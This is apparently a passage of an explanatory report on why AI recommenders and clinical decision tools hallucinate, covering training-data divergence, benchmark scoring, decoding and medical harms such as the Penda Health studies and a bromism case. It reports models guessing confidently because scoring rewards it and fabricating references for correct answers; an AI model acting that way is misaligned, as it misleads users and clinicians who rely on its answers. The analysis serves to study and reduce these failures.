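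GPT-4o got many details wrong when it profiled MovieLens users from the films they had watched. Checked against the real details of 5,400 users, its profiles had the wrong occupation in 93.16% of cases, the wrong age in 73.68% and the wrong gender in 25.35%. A list of films is weak evidence of someone's job, and GPT-4o gave plausible answers instead. It made many users film critics, an occupation that doesn't occur in the dataset. It also labelled 85.9% of the users male, which exaggerated a real majority. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, also gave occupations outside the dataset's list, such as "film enthusiast".

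Asking the model twice would miss most of these errors. Park and colleagues repeated the runs and got a different occupation for 15.38% of users and a different age for 21.09%, so most of the wrong answers must have been the same both times.

A-LLMRec also recommended items that don't exist. These made up 4.07% of its recommendations on MovieLens, 7.40% on Amazon and 13.14% on Yelp, where one was "BistroChili's".

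These errors persisted through the five periods, with little sign that they compounded. The error rate for occupation stayed above 93%, so it had little room to rise. The systems' preference for popular items did grow. On MovieLens, A-LLMRec's recall, the share of the items a user went on to consume that it had recommended, fell by up to 6.19%. When the simulation drew half of the added items from users' real behaviour, recall rose by 23.74% over the same periods.

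Park and colleagues also examined which item in a user's history received the most attention from A-LLMRec. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item the system had added earlier, which they interpret as a sign of self-reinforcement. When half of the added items were real rather than recommended, the share fell to between 45% and 65%. This is close to what we would expect if the model attended to recent items regardless of who chose them, so the evidence for self-reinforcement is weaker. The full loop is also a deliberate stress test, since no real user accepts every recommendation.

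A false profile can also hide divergence. Once "film critic" is in the input, an explanation that appeals to the user's professional eye will count as supported. Developers should therefore check claims against the original records, not model-written text.

### Testing a dataset for divergence

A developer can measure divergence before training a model by drawing a random sample of training pairs, splitting each target into single statements, and counting how many of them the input supports. The statement-level metrics for explanations work in much the same way, but they check the model's output instead of the target.

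Suppose 200 reviews contain 1,000 statements and the input supports 400 of them. The divergence rate is then 60%. It also helps to count how many statements are supported by everything the system could look up when it makes a recommendation, such as product specifications and other customers' reviews. This evidence must exclude the target review, or every statement will count as supported. If the second count is 750, the developer could support another 350 statements by adding evidence to the input. The other 250 have no available support, so the developer has to remove them from the targets.

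People often disagree about what counts as support. Dhingra and colleagues had three workers judge each pair of box and sentence and took the majority view. Agreement was only fair because the workers sometimes differed on what one can reasonably infer. Fleiss' kappa was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For sweaters, the developer would need to decide in advance whether "merino wool" supports "soft".

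As with lists of recommendations, the error rate depends on the unit counted. The 62% for WikiBio is the share of references that contain any extra information. If each reference has five statements and errors are independent, a divergence rate of 20% per statement becomes 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, per reference.

### Filtering, rewriting and adding evidence

The simplest remedy, described by Ji and colleagues, is to score every training pair for hallucination and discard the worst. This suits data with low or moderate noise. On WikiBio, dropping every divergent pair would leave 38% of the data, or about 277,000 pairs, and would also discard the supported parts of the dropped sentences. When reviews are paired with bare item numbers, a strict filter would keep almost nothing except remarks like "great product".

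Rewriting the targets keeps more of the data. An annotator cuts the phrases that the source does not support, removes references to missing context and smooths the grammar. The sentence about Dahlquist would end at "drummer". The annotator has to compare the target with the input, because a tidy text can still diverge from it. The rewritten reviews that Kabongo and Guigue used left out the sister but kept the cute design, although a user number and an item number directly support neither detail. Kabongo and Guigue did not try to match the targets to the input, so the low precision of their models is not evidence against rewriting as a remedy.

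The developer can also correct the input instead of the target. Dušek and colleagues kept the crowd workers' restaurant descriptions and changed the attribute lists to match, so the list also placed Cotto in the city centre. They then trained TGen, a small neural generator, on the corrected pairs. On the original test set, its error rate fell from 4.27% of attributes to 0.12%.

This figure is weak evidence about hallucination, because nearly all of the errors were omissions. Additions fell only from 0.14% to 0.10%. But when Dušek and colleagues corrected the lists only where a worker had added something, TGen's additions on the corrected test set fell from 0.40% to 0.05%. When they corrected only the omissions, additions hardly changed, at 0.37%. The rates are tiny and the model is old, but this is fairly direct evidence that additions in the training data cause additions in the output.

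A recommender's developer has to adapt the method by taking the added evidence from something available when the model makes a real recommendation, such as a product description or earlier reviews. If the word "soft" enters the input only because the customer's review contains it, the model learns to rely on a clue that will be missing at that point.

Better evidence may also do little good while the training targets remain noisy. Xie and colleagues built a summariser that read retrieved reviews but learned to reproduce a real customer's review. Only 49.0% of its explanations were supported for films, 29.5% for hotels and 30.8% for restaurants. It beat PETER, which retrieves nothing, on films and hotels but did worse on restaurants. Their main system used the same retriever but wrote its explanations with a question-answering model trained to stay close to the text it was given. Adapting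 that model took only 100 hand-rewritten examples per dataset, and over 80% of the system's explanations were supported in all three domains. The two systems differ in other ways, including the use of keywords, so the targets may not account for the whole gap.

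## How training objectives, fine-tuning and decoding add to the problem

In the sweater example, a model trained only on true reviews still made false claims. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this can happen to language models in general. Their proof covers pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning and the method of choosing each word can then add more errors.

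### Why true text still leads to false output

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with taking a quiz in which the model labels statements valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. They show that a model that does badly on the quiz must also write falsehoods.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The model labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Then

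error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a falsehood. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text.

The proof starts with the falsehoods that pass as valid. If a tenth of all falsehoods pass, they take up at least a tenth of the model's output, because each has a probability above 1/|E|. Suppose the model also rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. If it is well calibrated, about a tenth of its output falls below the threshold. The true statements there can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so falsehoods must fill the rest of that tenth. The model therefore writes falsehoods nearly 20% of the time, although its quiz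 error rate is 10%.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is only about half a percent. Pretraining also keeps the calibration gap, δ, small, because a model with a gap could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

Hallucination is hardest to avoid when facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues therefore count *singletons*, the facts that occur exactly once in the training data. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of singletons is roughly the chance that the next fact will be one the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

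The exact theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is almost 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8%. With a billion examples, the term is half a point.

This fits Ravikumar's finding that models invent toys far more often than films, since film titles appear all over the web. The fit is loose, though, because a question about a birthday has one right answer, whereas a recommender can name any suitable item. A recommender that stuck to famous items would rarely invent anything, but few users need help finding films as well known as *The Godfather*. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs of a similar trade-off for language in general: a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss part of the valid range.

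One objection concerns the meaning of "false". *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is whatever the source of the documents contains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version lets the analyst decide which statements count as errors, so the objection applies less to it. The older definition suits a shop, where anything outside the catalogue already counts as an error.

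Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated model of language, but developers don't have to release a model straight from pretraining. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

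Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that has a probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average if it guesses and zero if it declines. Even a guess at someone's birthday, where *p* may be 1/365, scores higher on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. They argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests also train them to guess.

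Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper prints two). A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline.

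Standard measures of recommendation, such as recall, have the same flaw. Recall is the same whether tenth place holds an invented title or is left empty, so tuning a model on recall alone does not reward it for leaving the place empty.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much of the guessing by released models it explains. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. They point out that giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

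### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions. At the time, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on difficult questions. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including some in health and law. Models answer from memory, without tools, and another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

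Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the firm's figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

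Astra's 59% rate is the number of questions it answered wrongly divided by the number it either answered wrongly or declined. Correct answers are left out, so the rate is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 12 out of 100 questions wrongly. One gets 80 right and declines 8, so its rate is 12/20, or 60%. The other gets 40 right and declines 48, so its rate is 12/60, or 20%.

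Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has the best net score on the test, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. The net score appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which would mean Fable answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. For LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, that share is only 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions.

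Different definitions of hallucination can give very different rates for the same model. Fortune (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company's announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and later as 2%. OpenAI must have been counting something different from Artificial Analysis (2026), which measured 51% for the same model on the older version of its test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

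Artificial Analysis has also done roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for, by adding a penalty for guessing to a ranking that developers care about. Its overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If only accuracy counted, a model that knows 60% of the answers and would guess the rest correctly one time in ten could raise its score from 60 to 64 by guessing. In the index, the same model earns 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 points if it guesses every answer it doesn't know, and 10 × 0.60 + 5 = 11 points if it declines to answer those questions.

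AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and involves no users or catalogue. A model that declines an obscure question about tax law may still invent toys to fill a list of ten, because the request calls for ten names. Its hallucination rate on the benchmark can help a developer choose which models to try, but the developer still has to measure how often a model invents items on the real task.

### What the ordinary loss teaches about a catalogue

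When developers fine-tune a model to name a user's next item, the usual loss adds up, over the tokens of the item's title,

−log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the user's history and yₜ is the next correct token. To get P, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum for the whole vocabulary. Raising the probability of one token therefore means lowering the others, including tokens that could not continue the title of any real item.

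Suppose a toy shop sells a "Wooden Train" and "Wooden Blocks" but no "Wooden Dragon". The user bought the train, and the model has just produced "Wooden". Training changes each token's score in proportion to the numbers in the last two columns.

| Next token | Probability | Change under the ordinary loss | Change under the masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train (correct) | 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
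| Blocks (real item) | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Dragon (no such item) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Suppose a language model recommends toys for a shop that sells trains and blocks but no dragons, and the model starts out giving "Dragon" a high probability. The standard training loss then mostly lowers the probability of "Dragon". This is useful if the model generates text freely, because it learns what the shop sells this way. But many recommenders use constrained decoding, which allows only items in the catalogue and so blocks "Dragon" anyway. Most of the training signal then goes into ruling out an output that could never appear, and less goes into learning that a particular user prefers trains to blocks.

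Bohao Wang and colleagues removed this competition in *MSL* (2025). Their masked softmax loss divides only by the sum for tokens that can lead to a real item. In the example, the train's probability becomes 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6, and the update concerns only the choice between the two real toys. The training signal can become very weak, because a token that is the only valid continuation already has a probability of 1, which leaves nothing to learn. The method therefore also adjusts a temperature to flatten the probabilities during training.

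Using this loss alone to prevent invented items would be a mistake. It does not penalise the masked model for favouring the dragon, so without constrained decoding the model could well invent more items than a conventionally trained one.

### Asking the same question both ways

Recommenders that only answer "yes" or "no" about a given item can't invent items, but they can misjudge the user. *Logit Space Constrained Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a recommender by asking whether the user will like an item and then whether the user will dislike it. The paper counts two identical answers as a hallucination.

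Their method, LCFT, trains on such pairs. In one example, the user liked *The Godfather* and disliked *Star Wars*, and the item is *Iron Man*. The target is "No" for the positive instruction and "Yes" for the negative one. The loss is

L = L(LoRA) − λ Σ D(P₊ ‖ P₋)

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged. The first term is the ordinary token loss on both instructions. In the second term, P₊ and P₋ are the model's probabilities for the next token under the positive and negative instructions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two distributions move apart. The minus sign means training pushes them apart. The weight λ is 0.0001 or 0.00001, depending on the dataset.

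Deng and colleagues added LCFT to two existing recommenders built on 7-billion-parameter models. They measured AUC, the chance that the system scores a random liked item above a random disliked one, where 0.5 is random guessing. With 16 training examples, AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.701 on films and 0.564 to 0.602 on books. With 256 examples the gains were smaller, from 0.720 to 0.744 on films and 0.644 to 0.653 on books. On two full datasets, AUC rose from 0.730 to 0.745 for films and 0.811 to 0.822 for books.

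These gains in accuracy are modest but consistent. They don't show that the models hallucinate less, because Deng and colleagues never report how often the models contradicted themselves before and after. The only direct evidence comes from two sample users. For one, the conventionally trained model answered "No" to both questions about *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. The paper describes this as inferring that the user both likes and dislikes the film, but the answers mean that the user does neither. A real person can be indifferent to a film, although the training data label every rating as "liked" or "disliked".

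It is also unclear which part of LCFT helps. The reversed questions double the number of training examples. The version without the constraint scored about the same as the original recommender, but it may also have been trained without those extra examples.

The extra term can also reward confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that a user will like a film. A consistent model would give "Yes" a probability of 0.6 for the positive question and 0.4 for the negative one, which makes D about 0.08. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally consistent but raise D to about 1.76. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overconfidence, and the risk would be especially high for a system that declines when its confidence is low.

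### New products and old catalogues

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not already know can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. Early training probably teaches the model the form of a good answer, while later training makes it memorise facts for which it had no basis and so teaches it to state unsupported facts. Source-reference divergence has a similar effect, but fine-tuning on new facts can cause the problem even when the target matches its input perfectly.

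A shop's recommender has this problem whenever users' histories include products launched after pretraining. The developer can save a copy of the model after each pass through the data, measure how often it invents items for users who were not in the training set, and keep the last copy saved before that rate starts to rise.

The memorised catalogue then goes out of date. If 2% of a shop's products disappear each month, about 11% of the products in the training data will be gone after six months (1 − 0.98⁶). If the model still recommends every product in that data equally often, about one recommendation in nine will be for a product the shop no longer sells. The model will also never name most of the products added since, and a test for invented items cannot detect that omission.

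### How a small slip becomes a false title

During training, the model predicts each token from a correct beginning. In use, it has to continue from its own output, and it has had little training in continuing from a mistake. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*.

Errors in generated titles are especially hard to recover from, because once a token takes a title outside the set of real titles, no later token can bring it back. If each token has a 0.5% chance of doing this, the chance of at least one such error in a ten-token title is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. In an explanation, a model can correct itself in the next sentence, but more often it builds on the mistake. If it has called a cotton sweater "wool", the most natural continuation is to praise the sweater's warmth and advise washing it by hand, which adds false claims that follow from the first.

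Kalai and colleagues caution against blaming all hallucinations on generating text one word at a time. They point out that people also produce language this way, and that the errors in their theorem come from fitting the distribution of text, regardless of the order in which the words are generated.

### Temperature and beam search

The software that picks the tokens can reduce or increase hallucination. Its *temperature* setting, T, controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. The software divides each token's score by T before converting the scores to probabilities, which is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

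Suppose a token that continues a real title has a probability of 0.9 and one that leads to an invented title has a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 2, the invented title's probability rises to 25%. At 0.5 it falls to 1.2%, and it approaches zero as the temperature does. But if the invented title starts with a probability of 0.6, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises it to 69%. A low temperature makes the model choose its most probable answer more often, even when that answer is wrong. Artificial Analysis generally tests models at a temperature of 0, or 0.6 if they reason before answering, so high temperatures can't explain the high guessing rates on AA-Omniscience.

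*Beam search* keeps the *k* most likely partial texts at each step instead of committing to one. For example, a title might begin with "Wooden" (probability 0.6) or "Red" (0.4). The most likely next word is "Train" (0.4) after "Wooden" and "Kite" (0.9) after "Red", so "Wooden Train" has a total probability of 0.24 and "Red Kite" has 0.36. Software that always takes the most likely next token produces "Wooden Train", but beam search with *k* = 2 also keeps "Red" after the first step and so finds "Red Kite".

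Recommenders use beam search because the finished texts form a ranked list, so a beam of ten gives ten items. If only six titles are likely for a user, the search fills the other four places with less likely text, which is more often invented. Beam search also favours short titles, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. Developers can correct for length, but a long title whose ending is almost certain may then outrank a far more probable title. The recommendation would be poor, though the title would not necessarily be invented.

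### Finding the cause

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) groups the causes of hallucination by whether they arise in the data, in training or during generation, and notes that they can interact. For example, incomplete data may do little harm until the temperature is high. A developer should therefore change one thing at a time and keep the same users and the same matcher throughout.

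| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents obscure items but rarely famous ones | Facts that were rare in pretraining | Group requests by how well known the suitable items are. The invention rate should fall steadily as they become better known. |
| The model fills every list, even when nothing suits the request | Training or scoring that rewards guessing | Ask for items that cannot exist, with and without a stated penalty for errors. If the penalty makes it decline, it could have declined before. |
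| Titles are missing from today's catalogue but look genuine | Stale knowledge | Match them against the catalogue from the date of training as well. Only stale titles will appear there. |
| Inventions become more common late in fine-tuning | Training on facts the model did not know | Compare saved copies of the model on the same users, then retrain without the unfamiliar items. The late rise should disappear. |
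| Explanations mention details that the input lacks | Source-reference divergence | Count unsupported statements in the training targets, then retrain on a corrected sample. |
| The model gives the same answer to "like" and "dislike" | Weak sensitivity to the instruction | Reverse the question and leave the history unchanged. |
| A title starts correctly and then goes astray | A slip that later tokens build on | Supply the correct title up to and including the token where it slipped. If the model now finishes it correctly, the slip was to blame. |
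| Errors come and go between identical runs | High temperature | Repeat the runs at temperature 0. Errors that remain have another cause. |
| Errors gather at the bottom of the list | A beam or list that is too long | Calculate the invention rate for each rank, then ask for five items instead of ten. |

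## What goes wrong when the recommendation is a treatment

A developer can know the cause of a hallucination without knowing how much harm it could do. Some of the best evidence on harm in medicine comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but can diagnose and prescribe after three years of study and an internship. In 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. When an officer pressed it, the software sent the patient's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the model's advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. AI Consult is clinical decision support and, like the travel assistants, a recommender only in a loose sense.

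### Advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which officers had used the tool. Kenyan physicians compared the officer's first notes, GPT-4o's advice and the final notes.

| What the physicians found | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
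| Safety concern in the officer's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Hallucination in the advice | 50 | 3.4% |
| Harmful recommendation in the advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful recommendation fully or partly adopted | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the first notes fully or partly removed | 118 | 8.0% |

The abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118 consultations in the last row, but the results section lists 67 as fully mitigated and 51 as partly mitigated. The share with full mitigation is therefore 4.6%.

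In 14 of the 50 hallucinations, GPT-4o misread an abbreviation or drug name. For example, it expanded "FGC", which the officer had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In eight cases its advice contradicted the notes, for example by stating that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the officer had recorded nothing about hydration. In another eight it misinterpreted a measurement, such as an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The reviewers did not explain the other 20 clearly enough to classify.

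Officers adopted 58% of the 115 harmful recommendations, 25 of them fully and 42 partly. Agweyu and colleagues compare this with 22% for beneficial advice and conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Reviewers had rated 37 of the harmful recommendations as major safety concerns, and a later audit found that most of those 37 were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer can adopt that kind of advice by changing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means rewriting the notes. Officers made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations.

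The audit also found that many of the major cases were judgement calls, and one reviewer had contributed ten of them. The 7.8% figure is therefore less certain than its confidence interval of 6.5% to 9.3% suggests.

Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and safety reports and found no adverse outcome from the harmful advice. However, officers had adopted only 67 of the recommendations. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, no injuries in 67 cases is compatible with an injury rate of up to about 4.5%. The records may also miss patients who got worse and went to another clinic.

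### Harmful without being invented

Even if all 50 hallucinations occurred in harmful responses, the other 65 harmful responses contained none. So a version of the tool that never hallucinated would still have given harmful advice in at least 4.4% of consultations. The true figure is probably higher, since some hallucinations, like the misread abbreviation, may have been harmless. The study's definition of hallucination was also broad, covering any clinically inaccurate information.

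Agreement with guidelines was no better as a test for harm. The physicians judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses fully or mostly followed Kenyan guidelines. Only 14 did not, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses must have fully or mostly followed them. The most common problem, in 54 cases, was an inappropriate medicine, which can be a standard treatment for a condition and still be wrong for a particular patient.

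A model can also recommend a suitable drug at a dangerous dose. Chase, Most and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, asked four models in autumn 2023 to plan treatment for intensive-care patients. For a patient with raised pressure in the skull, one model recommended 250 millilitres of a concentrated salt solution that doctors usually give in doses of 30 millilitres. The models are now obsolete, but the example still shows that a check of drug names would miss this kind of error.

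A model can also give sound advice but invent the support for it. On an exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, GPT-5 did as well as senior trainees or better. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some given for correct answers. A false reference would not harm a patient who received the recommended treatment. But a doctor who tried to check the reference would lose time, and one who saw it and didn't check might trust the model's next answer too much.

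### The redesigned tool

The first version of AI Consult depended on officers pressing the button, and they often ignored good advice. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background whenever an officer finishes an important part of the record. It shows a green tick if GPT-4o finds no problem, a yellow bell if it finds moderate concerns, and a red pop-up if it finds serious ones, which the officer must acknowledge.

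*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without this version over 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff took part in it. Independent physicians rated a random sample of the visits without knowing which officers had the tool, and found 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. About one treatment error was avoided for every 14 visits, which implies an error rate of roughly 49% with the tool and 57% without it. Such high rates suggest that the raters applied a demanding standard. They also often disagreed about whether a treatment was an error (Fleiss' kappa was 0.22).

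A green verdict from the tool was weak evidence that a treatment was safe. The physicians still found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. An officer who reads green as approval will therefore miss many errors.

Fewer recorded errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. A treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds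 of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in failures but does not establish a benefit.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 42 of them (4.2%) to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This rate can't be compared with the 7.8% for the first version, because the panel used a different scale and looked only at red alerts. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths to the tool. According to the trial report, the study was too small to detect rare harms, and in simulations cited there, detecting modest differences in such events took more than 100,000 patients.

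### Drug codes that do not exist

*TreatRAG* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies a recommender in a narrower sense, one with a fixed catalogue. The catalogue is the third level of the World Health Organization's drug classification (ATC-3), where each code stands for a group of related drugs. The model receives the diagnoses and prescriptions from a patient's earlier hospital visits, along with the diagnoses from the latest one, and has to name the drugs for the latest visit.

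TreatRAG adds the records of similar patients to the input. It splits each record into short sequences of words and compares the sets of sequences, A and B, from two patients:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two records is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. TreatRAG keeps only records whose similarity is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Usually fewer than six qualify, and if none do, it adds none.

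Liu and colleagues counted a term in the output as a hallucination if it matched no valid code. The table gives the results with and without similar patients. F1 is calculated against the codes that doctors prescribed.

| Model | Hallucinated terms, overall | Average share per patient | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioGPT | 84.41% → 39.85% | 70.37% → 28.21% | 0.14 → 0.34 |
| BioMistral | 72.83% → 32.76% | 57.17% → 17.50% | 0.23 → 0.54 |
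| Phi-3 | 86.18% → 86.16% | 69.63% → 25.43% | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| Flan-T5 | 42.26% → 37.66% | 60.38% → 58.65% | 0.23 → 0.30 |

Phi-3's overall rate of invalid terms hardly improved, although its average rate per patient fell by almost two thirds. A few very long lists of invalid terms could explain this. If three patients each get two valid terms and a fourth gets 94 invalid ones, the overall rate is 94%, but the average per patient is only 25%.

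All four models are small, and none had been trained on the codes, so the high rates are weak evidence about current systems. Many of the errors may be formatting mistakes. Liu and colleagues mention invented three-character codes, whereas a valid ATC-3 code has four. A model that wrote "C03" instead of "C03C", the code for one group of diuretics, would count as hallucinating even though it had only left off the last letter. The similar patients' records contain correctly written codes, so some of the improvement may come from the models copying the format.

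A valid drug code can still lead to a dangerous recommendation, because the same code can cover both safe and unsafe drugs for a patient. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RxEval* that the blood thinners heparin and enoxaparin share the code B01A, although only heparin is safe for patients with severe kidney impairment. TreatRAG would treat the two as the same recommendation. Its input also describes patients only by their diagnoses and prescriptions, so it may recommend a similar patient's drug to someone who is allergic to it.

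RxEval's test makes it almost impossible for a model to invent a treatment, because the model chooses from a list of specific drugs with their doses and routes. Each question describes a hospital patient up to the moment of a prescription. The list contains what the doctors prescribed and five wrong options that would suit a slightly different patient. For example, one wrong option is amoxicillin-clavulanate for pneumonia when the patient's record mentions a penicillin allergy.

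The best of 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set of drugs for 46.1% of the questions. This measure is strict, since one missing drug makes the whole answer wrong. The highest F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 77.1 out of 100. Probably few of the options marked wrong were acceptable, since a physician who checked 95 of them judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate. In the errors that Chen and colleagues examined, models either overlooked something stated in the record or failed to draw the right conclusion from it, and a complete and accurate drug catalogue would not have prevented either kind of error.

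### A patient poisoned by a salt substitute

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, August 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

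Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. Within a day of admission the man was seeing and hearing things that weren't there, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

His doctors inferred from the dates that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but they never saw the conversation, and nobody knows exactly what it contained. According to the case report, he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

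If the answer the man received was similar, it may not have contained a false sentence. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so a fact-checker using a chemistry reference would have passed the claim. The answer was dangerous because the man wanted something to eat. Asking what he wanted the substitute for would probably have prevented more harm than checking the chemistry.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

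A single case cannot show how common such injuries are. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to clinical harm. The harm may be rare, or doctors may seldom find out that a patient has followed a chatbot's advice. The man in this case did not mention his experiment until his condition had improved.

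### Advice that leaves something out

The Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, an older model. More recent evaluations suggest that a large part of the remaining risk comes from what models fail to recommend. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 real cases in which a general physician had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed.

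Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases. Even the worst system was therefore safer than no care, although few patients with access to a doctor have to choose between the two.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to measure omissions, gave GPT-5.2 an average harm score of 1.13 for what it left out and only 0.09 for what it recommended. A developer who counted only harmful recommendations would rank it as the safest of the models listed. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2 scored much worse for harmful recommendations, at 0.60 and 0.48, but DeepSeek's omissions did less harm than GPT-5.2's. Checking the output one statement at a time also misses omissions, because it tests only the advice that was given.

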